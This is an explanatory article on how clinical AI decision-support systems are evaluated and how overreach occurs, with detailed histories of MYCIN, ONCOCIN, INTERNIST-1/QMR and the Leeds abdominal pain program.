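# Earlier clinical AI systems and what their failures teach about overreach

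## What clinical AI systems do and how they are tested

Clinical artificial intelligence (AI) is software that does part of the reasoning in a patient's medical care. Physicians and programmers have built it since the early 1970s. Most of it is clinical decision support, which gives clinicians advice about a particular patient, such as a diagnosis, a recommended treatment, a risk score or an alert. Some of these programs performed well, but hardly anyone used them. Hospitals installed others widely before anyone outside the maker had tested them. There has also been a good deal of overreach, which means promising, selling or using a system beyond what its tests have shown.

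Clinical AI systems do different jobs. INTERNIST-1 and the Leeds abdominal pain program suggested diagnoses. MYCIN recommended antibiotics, and IBM's Watson for Oncology recommended cancer treatments. Computer-aided mammography marks suspicious spots on breast X-rays, while sepsis models search hospital records for patients who are about to deteriorate from an infection. Large language models, the newest of these systems, answer clinicians and patients in free text. MYCIN and INTERNIST-1 were expert systems, which reasoned from knowledge that specialists had written down, often as if-then rules. Most of the others derive their answers from data on past patients.

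### Measures of accuracy

Sensitivity is the share of patients with the condition whom the system flags. Specificity is the share of patients without the condition whom it does not flag. Monaghan, Rahman and colleagues (2021), in *Foundational Statistical Principles in Medical Research*, illustrate both with a study of 2,162 men who had a prostate biopsy. The test flagged men whose PSA density, the blood level of a prostate protein divided by the size of the gland, was 0.08 or more. Biopsy found significant cancer in 499 men, and the test had flagged 489 of them, a sensitivity of 98%. It left unflagged only 263 of the 1,663 men without such cancer, a specificity of 16%.

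Lowering the cut-off raises sensitivity but reduces specificity. At a cut-off of 0.15, the same test had a sensitivity of 72% and a specificity of 57%; at 0.05, the figures were 99.6% and 3%. A buyer can learn very little from a high sensitivity quoted alone, because a program that flags everybody has a sensitivity of 100%.

A doctor looking at an alert needs a different number, the positive predictive value, which is the share of flagged patients who have the condition. In the prostate study it was 26%. It depends on the test and also on prevalence, the share of all patients who have the condition:

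Positive predictive value = (sensitivity × prevalence) ÷ [(sensitivity × prevalence) + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence)]

The numerator is the share of all patients who are ill and flagged. The denominator adds the share who are well but flagged. In a hypothetical example, two hospitals each run a warning system with 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity on 10,000 patients.

| | Hospital A: 1 patient in 10 has the condition | Hospital B: 1 patient in 100 has it |
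|---|---|---|
| Patients with the condition | 1,000 | 100 |
| Correct alerts | 900 | 90 |
| False alerts | 900 | 990 |
| Positive predictive value | 50% | 8.3% |

The software is identical, but eleven of every twelve alerts at Hospital B are false. Doctors often don't expect this. Hefter, Hinkel and Hinkel (2026), in *Clinical expertise and cognitive reflection predict fewer misconceptions in Bayesian diagnostic reasoning*, gave eight problems of this type to 30 physicians and 56 students. Between 65% and 93% of participants got each problem wrong, and the physicians did not score significantly better than the students. The sample was small, but the result agrees with about forty years of earlier studies.

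Many models produce a risk between 0 and 100% and let the hospital choose the cut-off. The usual measure for these models is the AUC, the area under a curve that plots sensitivity against the rate of false alarms at every possible cut-off. The AUC is the chance that the model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen patient with the condition than to a randomly chosen patient without it. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and perfect ranking gives 1. Riley, Archer and colleagues (2024) note in *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 2)* that 0.8 may be high in one field, while 0.6 may be high in another where prediction is harder.

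A model can rank patients correctly and still get their risks wrong. Calibration is how closely predicted risks match the rates at which the condition occurs. If a well-calibrated model gives each patient in a group a 10% risk, about one in ten of them should turn out to have the condition. In *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions*, Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024) use the example of ADNEX, a model that estimates before surgery whether an ovarian tumour is malignant. It had an AUC of 0.91 in 894 women. Dividing all its estimates by 100 would leave the AUC unchanged, because the patients would stay in the same order, but surgeons who trusted the new numbers would withhold the more extensive operation from women at extremely high risk of cancer.

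Even a well-calibrated model may not be worth using, depending on how much harm its errors do. For ADNEX, experts often recommend the bigger operation at a risk of 10% or more, which means accepting up to nine unnecessary operations for each necessary one. Statisticians use this ratio to calculate a score called net benefit, in which they count the true positives and subtract, in this case, a ninth of a point for each false positive. They then compare the result with the scores for treating everybody and treating nobody. Riley and colleagues examine a model that predicts the return of breast cancer with a reasonable AUC of 0.71 at five years. For doctors whose risk threshold for treatment is below 38%, the model offered no advantage over treating every patient.

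Treatment advice is also hard to test, because a biopsy can't show which drug was the right one. Evaluators often fall back on concordance, the share of cases in which the system's advice matches what a group of doctors chose.

### The order of evidence

A developer first measures a model's accuracy on its own data, and the result is nearly always too high because of overfitting, in which the model picks up accidents of the patients it learned from along with the real patterns. Collins, Dhiman and colleagues (2024) demonstrated this in *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 1)*, using records of 20,207 trauma patients. They repeatedly built models to predict death from four real clinical variables and ten columns of random noise, and tested each model on the patients used to build it. A model built on all the data had an AUC of about 0.815, but with small samples the apparent AUC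 ranged from 0.7 to just under 1. Developers can correct for much of this through internal validation, which means repeatedly holding back or resampling part of the data. This can show that the data contain a usable signal, but not whether the same signal exists elsewhere.

External validation means testing the finished model on patients from places or periods that played no part in building it. Scores usually drop. *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model* (Van Calster, Steyerberg and colleagues, 2023) cites a study of 104 models for cardiovascular disease whose median AUC fell from 0.76 in the original data to 0.64 in new data. In radiology, *Explainability and Trust in Deep Learning for Cancer Imaging* (2026) reports a review of 86 deep-learning algorithms in which 81% did worse on outside images, and nearly a quarter lost 0.10 or more of AUC. A good external result is evidence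 only about one more hospital at one time. It also usually comes from old records, so clinicians never saw the output and it could not affect patients' care.

Hospitals start to fill that gap with a trial run in live care. They often begin with a silent trial, in which the model runs on current patients but clinicians cannot see its predictions. *Clinically-applicable prediction of hospital stay and patient similarity retrieval in paediatric cardiology* (2026) describes a six-month silent trial in 2024 at Great Ormond Street Hospital, a children's hospital in London. The model predicted length of stay at each of 1,052 admissions, and the researchers later compared the predictions with the actual stays. A silent trial can reveal that laboratory results arrive too late for the model to use, or that its accuracy has fallen since development. To learn how clinicians would use the predictions,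 the hospital has to display them, usually to a small group at first, and watch which advice clinicians follow, which they override and how much time it all takes.

An outcome trial tests whether patients fare better when the system is used. Ideally, researchers assign patients, wards or clinics at random to care with or without it and count deaths, days in hospital, or cancers found between screening rounds. Such trials are slow and expensive, and strictly speaking their results apply only to the version and workflow tested. They are also rare. In *Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Internal Medicine*, Taj, Osman and colleagues (2026) searched five databases for studies that compared AI advice in live use with ordinary care in general adult medicine, and found nine. Care fairly consistently became quicker or more thorough. Four studies reported fewer deaths, but three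 of those had not assigned patients at random.

A broader count is much more favourable. Ceccarelli, Montagnani and colleagues (2026), in *Effectiveness of Artificial Intelligence Systems in Healthcare*, collected 54 randomised trials and classed 40 as positive. Much of the difference comes from what the trials measured. "Positive" meant that a trial met its own goal, such as finding more polyps or getting patients to take their medicine, and 22 of the 54 tested programs that coach or converse. Among the 15 trials of prediction and decision support, results were mixed and depended on how the tool fitted into daily work. In one trial that Taj and colleagues include, software that reads electrocardiograms raised new diagnoses of a weakly pumping heart from 1.6% to 2.1% of patients across 45 primary care sites. This is a real gain in diagnosis, but it does not establish that those patients lived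 longer.

### Why accuracy falls at a new hospital

The most obvious cause is that the patients differ. In an ovarian tumour study described by Van Calster and colleagues (2023), 26% of patients at cancer centres had a malignant tumour, compared with 10% elsewhere, and every model ranked patients better at the cancer centres. Patients who resemble one another are also harder to rank, and Van Calster and colleagues attribute about a third of the fall in the 104 cardiovascular models to this.

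A model's performance can also depend on how a hospital handles and records its patients. Researchers trained a model to find hip fractures on X-rays, and it reached an AUC of 0.78. When they compared fracture patients with others of similar age, sex, weight and symptoms, the AUC fell to 0.67. When they also matched the scanner and the urgency of the order, it fell to 0.52, close to guessing. Much of the model's apparent accuracy had come from how the hospital handled patients with suspected fractures, which may differ at other hospitals. In another study of ovarian tumours, the recorded share of women taking hormonal therapy also varied by clinician, from about 0 to 20%, partly because some clinicians asked more thoroughly than others.

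Experts also disagree about what counts as the disease. When seven expert radiologists judged 100 chest X-rays for pneumonia, all seven agreed on 52. A model that learned from one group's diagnoses will make "errors" by another group's standard, and engineering cannot remove them.

A model's predictions can become less accurate over time. EuroSCORE, a model that predicts death in hospital after heart surgery, increasingly overestimated the risk across 317,292 operations in Britain and Ireland between 2001 and 2011. Actual mortality fell from 4.1% to 2.8% while the average prediction rose from 5.6% to 7.6%. The AUC showed no steady decline, so anyone who tracked only the AUC would have missed the problem. A useful model can also look inaccurate if doctors act on its warning and prevent the event it predicted.

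Van Calster and colleagues conclude from this that nobody should call a model "validated" once and for all. They write that good results from tens of varied hospitals would be reassuring but would not guarantee good results at the next hospital, which should run its own check first.

### How clinicians respond to the advice

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's advice when one's own judgement or the evidence should have overruled it. A doctor may act on a wrong suggestion, or fail to act because no alert came. *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026) describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build confidence, but twelve of the next 40 were wrong. On those twelve, correct ratings fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced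 readers and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced readers. The product was fictitious and erred far more often than a hospital would tolerate, so the size of the effect in practice is uncertain.

Alert fatigue, the opposite problem, is clinicians' growing habit of ignoring warnings when most of them prove false or useless. Clinicians override between 49% and 96% of the alerts that appear as they write an order, according to *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue* (2017). Many of those overrides are justified, but dismissing alerts can become automatic, and clinicians may then dismiss true ones too. Hospital B in the invented example, where eleven in twelve alerts are false, would be a likely place for this to happen, and a test on old records would not reveal it.

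### Four forms of overreach

*Claims beyond the evidence* are the plainest kind of overreach. A maker, researcher or hospital announces that a system can do something no test has shown it can do, or presents accuracy on the developer's own data as if it held everywhere.

*Use in untested settings* can happen even when the research is honest. The published results are sound, but someone then applies the system to other patients, in another country or for another task.

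Treating accuracy or agreement as proof of benefit skips the last step in the order of evidence. Van Calster and colleagues argue in their 2024 paper that good AUC and calibration do not justify concluding that a model can guide decisions. Agreement with doctors is even weaker evidence, because a system that agrees with doctors who chose badly repeats their mistake, and if they chose well without it, the agreement gives them no reason to change anything.

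*Adoption faster than independent checking* can happen without anyone making a false statement. Hospitals install a system because it comes with their record software or because neighbouring hospitals use it, and outside researchers test it years later, if at all. *From bedside to bench* (2026) describes studies of real-world impact as worryingly scarce, even for prediction tools in routine use. In remarks published by Medical Brief, Derek Angus, lead author of a 2025 report on AI in health care from a summit held by the medical journal JAMA, said that "the tools that are most adopted have been least evaluated" and that the best-evaluated tools had been the least adopted.

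## Rule-based expert systems of the 1970s and 1980s: MYCIN and INTERNIST-1

In December 1970 William Schwartz, a physician at Tufts University in Boston, published a forecast for the year 2000 in the *New England Journal of Medicine*. He wrote in *Medicine and the Computer* (Schwartz, 1970) that computing would probably affect medicine mainly by "augmenting and, in some cases, largely replacing the intellectual functions of the physician". He expected psychological, organisational, legal and economic problems, and wanted policy-makers to prepare for them.

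Schwartz, Patil and Szolovits (1987), the latter two computer scientists at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, reported in *Artificial Intelligence in Medicine* that few programs, if any, were working as consultants to physicians. They found doctors' scepticism understandable, because doctors had been hearing for decades that computers would soon help with difficult diagnoses. They still thought a range of useful programs was possible by 2000 with continued research, but unlikely much earlier.

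Enthusiasm had spread well beyond the researchers by then. *Will Computers Dehumanize Medical Care* (1984), an article for family doctors, cited work at the University of Pittsburgh on patients who arrive without a diagnosis. Responding properly to such a patient can take at least 300,000 pieces of information, and the article said computers would make this manageable.

Researchers and commentators overreached in the 1970s and 1980s by promising too much for expert systems. Hospitals hardly deployed the programs, so they had little chance to harm anyone. The two best known were MYCIN, at Stanford University, and INTERNIST-1, at the University of Pittsburgh. Their developers tested them seriously and published the faults they found.

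### How MYCIN reasoned

Doctors often have to treat a severe infection before the laboratory has identified the organism. Edward Shortliffe and his colleagues at Stanford built MYCIN for that situation, first for blood infections and later for meningitis. The program had to work out which organisms were probably making the patient ill and which drugs would work best against them.

The team wrote the specialists' knowledge into the program as if-then rules. Shortliffe (1976), in *Details of the Consultation System*, gives a typical one. If an organism is gram-negative (it does not hold a standard purple dye), rod-shaped and aerobic, then there is strongly suggestive evidence, 0.8 on MYCIN's scale, that it belongs to the Enterobacteriaceae, the family that includes *E. coli*. The original system had 200 rules, and by 1978 there were almost 500. Each rule was a separate unit, so the team could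 add one without reprogramming the rest.

A MYCIN consultation started from the goal and worked backwards. Under the top rule, in effect, if an organism needed treatment, the program listed the drugs that might work against it and picked the best. To apply this rule, the program had to establish whether any organism needed treatment. Under another rule, an organism needed treatment if it was associated with significant disease, so the program turned to its rules about significance. Under one of these, an organism from a normally sterile part of the body was probably significant. No rule could establish where the sample had come from, so the program prompted the doctor for this information and used the answer to work back up the chain.

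For laboratory results, MYCIN asked the doctor first and used its rules only if the doctor did not know. For matters of judgement, such as whether an earlier drug had worked, it tried the rules first. This avoided most irrelevant questions. It also left a record of the rule behind each question, so a doctor could type WHY to see the reasoning.

Medical evidence is rarely conclusive, so MYCIN attached a certainty factor to every conclusion, a number from −1 (disproved) to +1 (certain), with 0 for no evidence or evenly balanced evidence. Doctors could also give a degree of certainty for their answers. A doctor who was unsure whether bacteria grew in clumps or chains could enter 6 out of 10 for clumps and 3 for chains.

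When a rule had several conditions, the program took the lowest certainty among them and multiplied it by the rule's factor. Suppose the organism in the earlier example is definitely gram-negative (1.0), probably a rod (0.8) and perhaps aerobic (0.6). The lowest certainty is 0.6, and multiplying it by the rule's factor of 0.8 gives 0.48 for Enterobacteriaceae. If any condition had a certainty of 0.2 or below, the program dropped the rule.

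Often two rules supported the same conclusion. If the first gave it a certainty of *a* and the second a certainty of *b*, both positive, MYCIN combined them like this:

Combined certainty = a + b(1 − a)

If one rule contributes 0.6 and the other 0.5, the combined certainty is 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.8. The first rule leaves a gap of 0.4 below full certainty, and the second closes half of that gap. A third rule at 0.5 would bring the total to 0.9. The order of the rules doesn't affect the total, which can never exceed 1.

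The formula is convenient, but it gives both rules full credit even when their evidence overlaps, so two signs of the same inflammation would count twice. Probability theory can handle such overlaps, but in the 1970s researchers thought it would require too many estimates to be practical in medicine. Szolovits and Pauker, in *Categorical and Probabilistic Reasoning in Medicine Revisited*, call certainty factors idiosyncratic and note that they needed revision after proving inadequate in use.

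The exact values of MYCIN's certainty factors seem to have had little effect on its advice. *The Problem of Evaluation*, a chapter in the 1984 book on MYCIN that Shortliffe edited with Bruce Buchanan, describes an experiment in which Clancey and Cooper made the scale of certainty factors coarser or finer over a wide range. The recommendations barely changed. The builders concluded that the content of the rules mattered more than the numbers attached to them.

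MYCIN chose drugs using figures from Stanford Hospital's laboratory. A sample of *Pseudomonas*, a bacterium that resists many antibiotics, had a 96% chance of responding to gentamicin and a 65% chance of responding to carbenicillin. The program then checked the leading drug for contraindications such as allergies, and looked for a single drug that would cover several suspected organisms. Doctors at another hospital would have received advice suited to Stanford's bacteria unless their hospital entered its own resistance figures.

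### The blinded evaluation of 1979

The Stanford group tested MYCIN's advice three times. In the first two studies, specialists who knew they were judging a computer approved of about 75% of the advice. This disappointed the builders, who had wanted at least 90% before any clinical use. They suspected that the specialists judged a program more strictly than they would a colleague. One specialist had objected that the computer did not have an adequate sense of how sick the patient was. The builders also did not know what a human expert would have scored.

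Yu, Fagan and colleagues (1979) dealt with both problems in *An Evaluation of MYCIN's Advice*. A physician who did not know MYCIN's rules for meningitis picked ten difficult cases from a county hospital's records. Five Stanford specialists in infectious disease, a research fellow, a resident and a medical student each read a written summary of every case and prescribed treatment, with no time limit and any reference book they wanted. MYCIN worked from the same summaries. The researchers added the treatment the patients had actually received, which made nine human prescribers and one program.

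Eight outside specialists who had published on meningitis then rated all ten prescriptions for each case. The specialists did not know who had written each prescription, or that one came from a computer. A prescription was acceptable if the specialist considered it equivalent to their own choice or a reasonable alternative.

| Prescriber | Acceptable ratings, out of 80 | Cases in which most evaluators accepted the treatment, out of 10 | Cases in which the treatment missed a treatable organism |
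|---|---|---|---|
| MYCIN | 52 (65%) | 7 | 0 |
| Specialist 1 | 50 (62.5%) | 5 | 1 |
| Specialist 2 | 48 (60%) | 5 | 1 |
| Research fellow | 48 (60%) | 5 | 1 |
| Specialist 3 | 46 (57.5%) | 4 | 0 |
| Treatment actually given | 46 (57.5%) | 7 | 0 |
| Specialist 4 | 44 (55%) | 5 | 0 |
| Resident | 36 (45%) | 3 | 1 |
| Specialist 5 | 34 (42.5%) | 3 | 0 |
| Medical student | 24 (30%) | 1 | 3 |

MYCIN scored highest, at 65%, while the five specialists scored between 42.5% and 62.5%. Its lead over the best of them was only two ratings out of 80, which suggests that it prescribed about as well as Stanford's specialists for meningitis cases on paper. MYCIN also missed no treatable organism and used drugs sparingly. The county hospital's doctors had missed none either, but they had given two or three drugs in eight of the ten cases, and in six of those eight, one drug or none would have been enough.

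Yu and colleagues acknowledged that ten cases were very few. They had deliberately chosen hard ones, so the results may not hold for routine patients. People had also prepared the summaries, so the study did not test whether a busy doctor would give the program the right information. Yu and colleagues wrote that the program's effect on patient care was still an open question.

The ratings measured agreement with experts who did not agree very well with one another. In one case MYCIN prescribed penicillin, as did four of the evaluators. The other four wanted a second drug until the laboratory had identified the organism, and they marked MYCIN's choice unacceptable. A later analysis in *The Problem of Evaluation* found that two of these experts, picked at random, would disagree about four prescriptions in ten. The evaluators' own recommendations averaged about 70% when the analyst scored them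 against each other, and half of the evaluators outscored all ten prescribers. The 75% that had disappointed the builders was probably close to what human experts could achieve on such a test.

In the same chapter, MYCIN's builders define a correct answer as one that agreed with the experts, even if the experts turned out to be wrong. They had considered using patients' recovery as the standard, but some patients die despite the best treatment and others improve on the wrong drug. Such cases make recovery an unreliable measure in a study of ten patients. An outcome trial with many more patients could have averaged them out, but nobody ran one.

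### Why MYCIN never reached the wards

The team had intended from the start to test MYCIN on hospital wards. According to *Major Lessons from This Work*, the last chapter of the 1984 book, this test never took place, and the group retired the program's knowledge base on infections in 1978, a year before the blinded evaluation was published.

Some of the reasons had little to do with doctors. Two infectious disease specialists were leaving Stanford, money for extending the rules was hard to find, and the computer scientists preferred to build a new system without MYCIN's design flaws. But in another chapter, *Human Engineering of Medical Expert Systems*, the builders write that they could have started a clinical test with relatively little extra effort. They held back because they knew doctors were unlikely to accept the program, however good its decisions were.

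Doctors did not feel they needed MYCIN. Most were satisfied with their own choice of antibiotics, despite evidence that physicians often chose badly. MYCIN would also have added to their work. A doctor about to prescribe would have had to find a free terminal, log on and answer a series of typed questions, many of them about laboratory results already stored in other Stanford computers. The team lacked the resources to link the machines, and MYCIN ran on a shared research computer that could not offer a reliable hospital service anyway. When that computer was busy, a consultation could take 30 minutes or even an hour.

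MYCIN's drug knowledge then went out of date. Yu and colleagues had listed up-to-date knowledge among the program's strengths, because its advice on doses was more recent than any textbook's. In the five years after the group stopped work on it, a new generation of cephalosporins, a family of antibiotics, changed the treatment of several common infections, and MYCIN's rules did not cover these drugs. A hospital that had installed the program in 1978 and never updated it would soon have been giving doctors obsolete advice, despite the program's excellent score in a published evaluation.

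*The Problem of Evaluation* sets out nine stages between an expert system's first design and its general release. MYCIN completed the fourth, a structured test of its decisions, but few other expert systems got that far. Many never passed the third, in which the builders run informal test cases and correct errors. The fifth stage tests whether the intended users will accept the system, and essentially no expert system had been formally tested for this.

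### ONCOCIN in the cancer clinic

The Stanford group chose its next problem with these obstacles in mind. Its next system, ONCOCIN, advised on chemotherapy for patients in studies of experimental treatment plans. These plans, called protocols, were already documented in detail, so much of the knowledge was available to encode. Stanford's oncology clinic began limited use of the system in May 1981.

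Before ONCOCIN, doctors in the clinic filled in a paper flow sheet at each visit. The new system put the same sheet on a screen. After examining the patient, the doctor entered blood counts and other findings on a 21-key pad, with the digits laid out as on a push-button telephone. Meanwhile, a second program worked out the treatment, so the recommendation was usually ready when the doctor finished typing. The doctor could accept or change it. The process took 5 to 7 minutes and replaced the paperwork. Doctors could learn it in one 30-minute training session.

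Daily use exposed problems that a test on old cases would have missed. The program annoyed doctors by interrupting them with extra questions and required them to justify trivial changes in dose, such as those made to suit the available pill sizes. The team corrected both faults. One of the most welcome additions was a small printer that produced the note for the patient's chart, which saved the doctor from dictating it.

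ONCOCIN was a modest success. It handled only some of the clinic's patients and protocols, and the team kept a data manager available whenever it was running. The group studied doctors' attitudes, the completeness of the records and the quality of treatment decisions, none of which shows whether patients did better. Other clinics could not easily copy the arrangement. Some years later, Szolovits and Pauker wrote that the lack of usable electronic patient data was perhaps the greatest obstacle to decision support. Clinicians still had to type in the facts of each case, often in a different format and vocabulary for each program.

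### INTERNIST-1's disease profiles

MYCIN and ONCOCIN each covered a narrow area of medicine. Adding enough rules to cover a whole field was difficult because, as Schwartz, Patil and Szolovits explain, seemingly independent rules can interact, and new rules often interfere with old ones in ways that are hard to predict or repair. They found that nearly all the successes of rule-based systems were outside medicine, in jobs such as tracing faults on telephone lines, where a missed fault does less damage than a missed diagnosis.

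INTERNIST-1 was meant to cover all of internal medicine and used a different method. Its medical knowledge came from Jack Myers, a former chairman of medicine at Pittsburgh with a photographic memory and a national reputation for solving difficult cases. Harry Pople, a computer scientist, designed the reasoning, and Randolph Miller joined in 1973 as a medical student. Miller (2010) recalls in *A History of the INTERNIST-1 and Quick Medical Reference (QMR) Computer-Assisted Diagnosis Projects* that the first version reasoned from the causes of disease. Its running time grew exponentially with the number of findings, and the team abandoned it after a year.

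The second version matched the patient against stored descriptions of diseases. Each profile listed the findings that doctors had reported in patients with the disease, 85 of them on average, and gave each finding two numbers. *Evoking strength*, from 0 to 5, was how strongly the finding suggests the disease. *Frequency*, from 1 to 5, was how often patients with the disease have the finding. Miller compares the first to positive predictive value and the second to sensitivity. These are some of the entries for alcoholic hepatitis, an inflammation of the liver caused by drinking:

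| Finding | Evoking strength | Frequency |
|---|---|---|
| Fever | 0 | 4 |
| Jaundice | 1 | 3 |
| History of chronic alcoholism | 2 | 4 |
| Mallory bodies (clumps of abnormal protein) in a liver biopsy | 3 | 3 |
| Neutrophils (a type of white blood cell) in a particular part of the liver biopsy | 3 | 5 |

Most patients with alcoholic hepatitis have a fever, but many other illnesses also cause fever, so a fever alone is no reason to suspect alcoholic hepatitis. The neutrophils are far more informative because they appear in essentially every case and alcoholic hepatitis is their most common cause.

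A third number, *import*, rated how important it was to explain a finding, regardless of the disease. It ran from 1, for a finding common in healthy people that a doctor can easily disregard, to 5, for a finding that one of the final diagnoses must explain. The program used all three numbers to score each disease, adding points for findings the disease explained and subtracting points for expected findings the patient did not have and for important findings the disease left unexplained.

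Miller reprints a consultation about a woman over 55 with jaundice, an enlarged liver and fluid in the abdomen. The user entered about fifty findings that were present and fifteen that were absent. The program ranked chronic active hepatitis first, set aside the findings that this disease would not explain, and identified one serious alternative, primary biliary cirrhosis. It then asked questions that might distinguish the two, covering the history and physical examination before costly or risky tests. After several negative answers, it concluded that the diagnosis was hepatitis.

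After that, the program went back to the leftover findings. The profiles linked related diseases. Because hepatitis can lead to fluid in the abdomen and to a brain disorder, the program gave those two diagnoses extra points and concluded both. This let it diagnose several diseases in one patient, which was difficult for programs that treated all diseases as competing explanations. But it had no good way to determine when to stop, so the users ended the session themselves. Otherwise, it would have gone on trying to explain the woman's arthritis and pleurisy.

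### The 1982 test

In 1982 Miller, Pople and Myers published a test of INTERNIST-1 on 19 cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, which regularly prints a case from Massachusetts General Hospital with an expert's discussion and the confirmed diagnosis. The cases contained 43 confirmed diagnoses. INTERNIST-1 made 25 of them, the hospital's clinicians made 28, and the experts who discussed the cases made 35. This was an impressive result on cases that doctors had picked for their difficulty, but Miller, Pople and Myers concluded that INTERNIST-1 was not reliable enough for clinical use.

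INTERNIST-1 could not represent the order in which symptoms appeared. In appendicitis, pain typically starts around the navel, moves to the lower right of the abdomen within hours, and is followed by fever. A patient with Crohn's disease, a chronic inflammation of the bowel, may have had the lower right pain and the fever for a long time before any pain near the navel. The program represented these two histories almost identically, apart from a label of "acute" or "chronic". It also represented severity poorly and could not reason about anatomy. Neurologists, for example, work out where the damage must be before they ask what caused it.

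Pople started on a successor, CADUCEUS, to overcome these limits. It needed far more detailed knowledge about each disease, which the medical literature seldom supplied because few published studies described how an illness developed over time. Myers eventually pointed out that he had already spent a decade on the existing profiles and did not have another "person-century" left.

### The cost of maintaining the knowledge

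For each new profile, a student or physician read 50 to 250 journal articles, usually over two to four weeks of full-time work. A finding was included only if at least two separate groups had reported it in their own patients. Myers and his colleagues then reviewed the profile and tested it on a textbook case and on harder ones. When the program missed a confirmed diagnosis, someone had to look for gaps in its knowledge base, but Myers allowed a correction only if the literature supported it. He did not want to tune the numbers until the test cases came out right, which would have led to overfitting, a problem later builders of statistical models had to guard against.

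Miller puts the total work on INTERNIST-1's knowledge base at about 50 person-years. The team reviewed the literature on each disease again every five to ten years, so the work never really finished. But Miller estimates that the known findings of a typical disease change by only 1% to 3% a year, whereas the preferred drugs for a condition may change within a few years. MYCIN's knowledge was about drug choice, so it went out of date faster.

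### From the "Greek Oracle" to QMR

INTERNIST-1 was even slower to use than MYCIN. A case typically took 60 to 90 minutes, because the user had to translate the patient's record into the program's vocabulary of several thousand findings, enter them, and wait for the program to analyze them. Only people with an account on the research computer at Stanford could run it.

Miller came to think the whole approach was wrong. He called it the "Greek Oracle" model, in which the doctor hands over everything known about the patient and waits for a diagnosis. But few doctors lose all their diagnostic ability when they meet a difficult case, and most need help with one particular point. In the mid-1980s he and Myers used the existing profiles to build Quick Medical Reference (QMR), a set of tools for personal computers that answered in seconds or minutes.

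A doctor could use QMR as an electronic textbook, for example to look up which diseases resemble gout. A doctor with a diagnosis in mind could ask which of the patient's findings that diagnosis explained and which further findings would help confirm it. QMR could also suggest diagnoses from a few findings. Given a fever, a particular heart murmur, a slightly enlarged spleen and mild anaemia, it ranked 135 possibilities, with subacute bacterial endocarditis, an infection of the heart's lining, at the top. Schwartz, Patil and Szolovits thought such lists were too long to narrow a diagnosis much, but useful for checking that the doctor had not overlooked anything.

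QMR went on sale in the early 1990s, and other companies sold similar programs. *Performance of Four Computer-Based Diagnostic Systems* (Berner, Webster and colleagues, 1994) compared QMR with Dxplain, Iliad and Meditel. Ten expert clinicians wrote summaries of 105 difficult cases from real patients. The researchers entered each case into all four programs, using each developer's vocabulary, and compared the programs' lists of possible diagnoses with the confirmed diagnosis and the experts' own lists.

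Each of the four programs listed the correct diagnosis in 52% to 71% of cases, and none was best on every measure. On average, experts considered only 19% to 37% of the diagnoses on a program's list relevant. The programs also left out more than half of the diagnoses that the experts had thought reasonable. However, each program added about two diagnoses per case that the experts had not thought of but accepted as relevant.

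These results are poor for a program meant to supply the diagnosis, but reasonable for one meant to remind a physician of possibilities. Berner and colleagues recommended the programs only for physicians who could pick out the relevant suggestions and ignore the rest. The study tested the programs without a doctor making the decisions, so it did not measure how well physicians would do this. Miller considered the doctor the most important part of the system and held that a mature program needed to be tested by clinicians using it during actual care.

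Miller's experience suggests that using QMR well took practice. Before the program went on sale, the team gave free copies to physicians who attended a tutorial of three half-days at the annual meeting of the American College of Physicians. Many arrived expecting functions that the program lacked and unaware of those it had. A one-hour lecture with a demonstration was not enough even for very capable clinicians, who had to work through problems of their own beside an experienced user. Miller suspects that sales eventually faltered because commercial buyers did not get enough of this kind of training. QMR was no longer on sale by 2010, when he wrote his history.

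## The Leeds abdominal pain program: strong results at one hospital, weaker ones elsewhere, 1972–1993

MYCIN and INTERNIST-1 relied on specialists' judgement of how strongly a finding pointed to a disease. At the University of Leeds in England, the surgeon Tim de Dombal and his colleagues instead recorded the findings and final diagnoses of patients with sudden abdominal pain, and used the frequencies to calculate what was probably wrong with the next patient. In 1972 they reported that their program had diagnosed patients more accurately than the senior surgeons on the same wards.

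Surgeons have to decide quickly whether a patient with sudden abdominal pain needs an operation. Liu, Wyatt and colleagues (2006) note in *Systematic reviews of clinical decision tools for acute abdominal pain*, a review for Britain's National Health Service (NHS), that 1.7% of patients die if an inflamed appendix bursts, compared with 0.3% if it does not. But about half of the patients who reach hospital with such pain have no identifiable serious cause. Surgeons anxious not to miss appendicitis operate on some of them unnecessarily, and in up to a quarter of operations they find nothing that required surgery.

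### How the program calculated a diagnosis

The program chose among seven diagnoses: appendicitis, gallbladder inflammation, bowel obstruction, pancreatitis, perforated ulcer, diverticular disease (inflamed pouches in the bowel wall) and "non-specific abdominal pain", the label used when doctors found no serious cause. The doctor filled in a form of about 36 items, such as the patient's age, where the pain started and whether the abdomen was rigid. A research assistant typed the answers into the computer, which printed a probability for each diagnosis.

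The calculation used Bayes' rule, which combines how common a disease is with how often each finding occurs in it. For every disease, the program worked out a score:

Score = share of patients with the disease × frequency of finding 1 in that disease × frequency of finding 2 in that disease × …

It then divided each score by the total for all seven diseases, so that the probabilities added up to 100%.

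In the Leeds study, 28% of patients had appendicitis and 49% had non-specific pain. Suppose doctors record a certain kind of tenderness in 80% of patients with appendicitis and 20% of those with non-specific pain. These two frequencies are invented, and the example ignores the other five diseases. A patient with the tenderness scores 0.28 × 0.80 = 0.224 for appendicitis and 0.49 × 0.20 = 0.098 for non-specific pain. The probability of appendicitis is 0.224 ÷ (0.224 + 0.098), or about 70%.

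Multiplying the frequencies is correct only if the findings are independent among patients with the same disease, and often they aren't. A second finding with the same frequencies would raise the calculated probability of appendicitis from 70% to 90%. But if that finding always accompanied the first, it would add no information, and the probability should stay at 70%. MYCIN's certainty factors had a similar fault.

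In practice, assuming that symptoms are independent may do less damage than one would expect. CLRC, a machine-learning research centre at Royal Holloway, University of London, analysed data on 6,387 patients with abdominal pain from an Edinburgh hospital. A simple Bayesian program diagnosed 74% of them correctly, close to the consultants' 76%. A version that did not assume independence diagnosed 65% correctly. One likely reason is that a program needs data on far more patients to learn how 33 symptoms occur together than to learn how often each one occurs.

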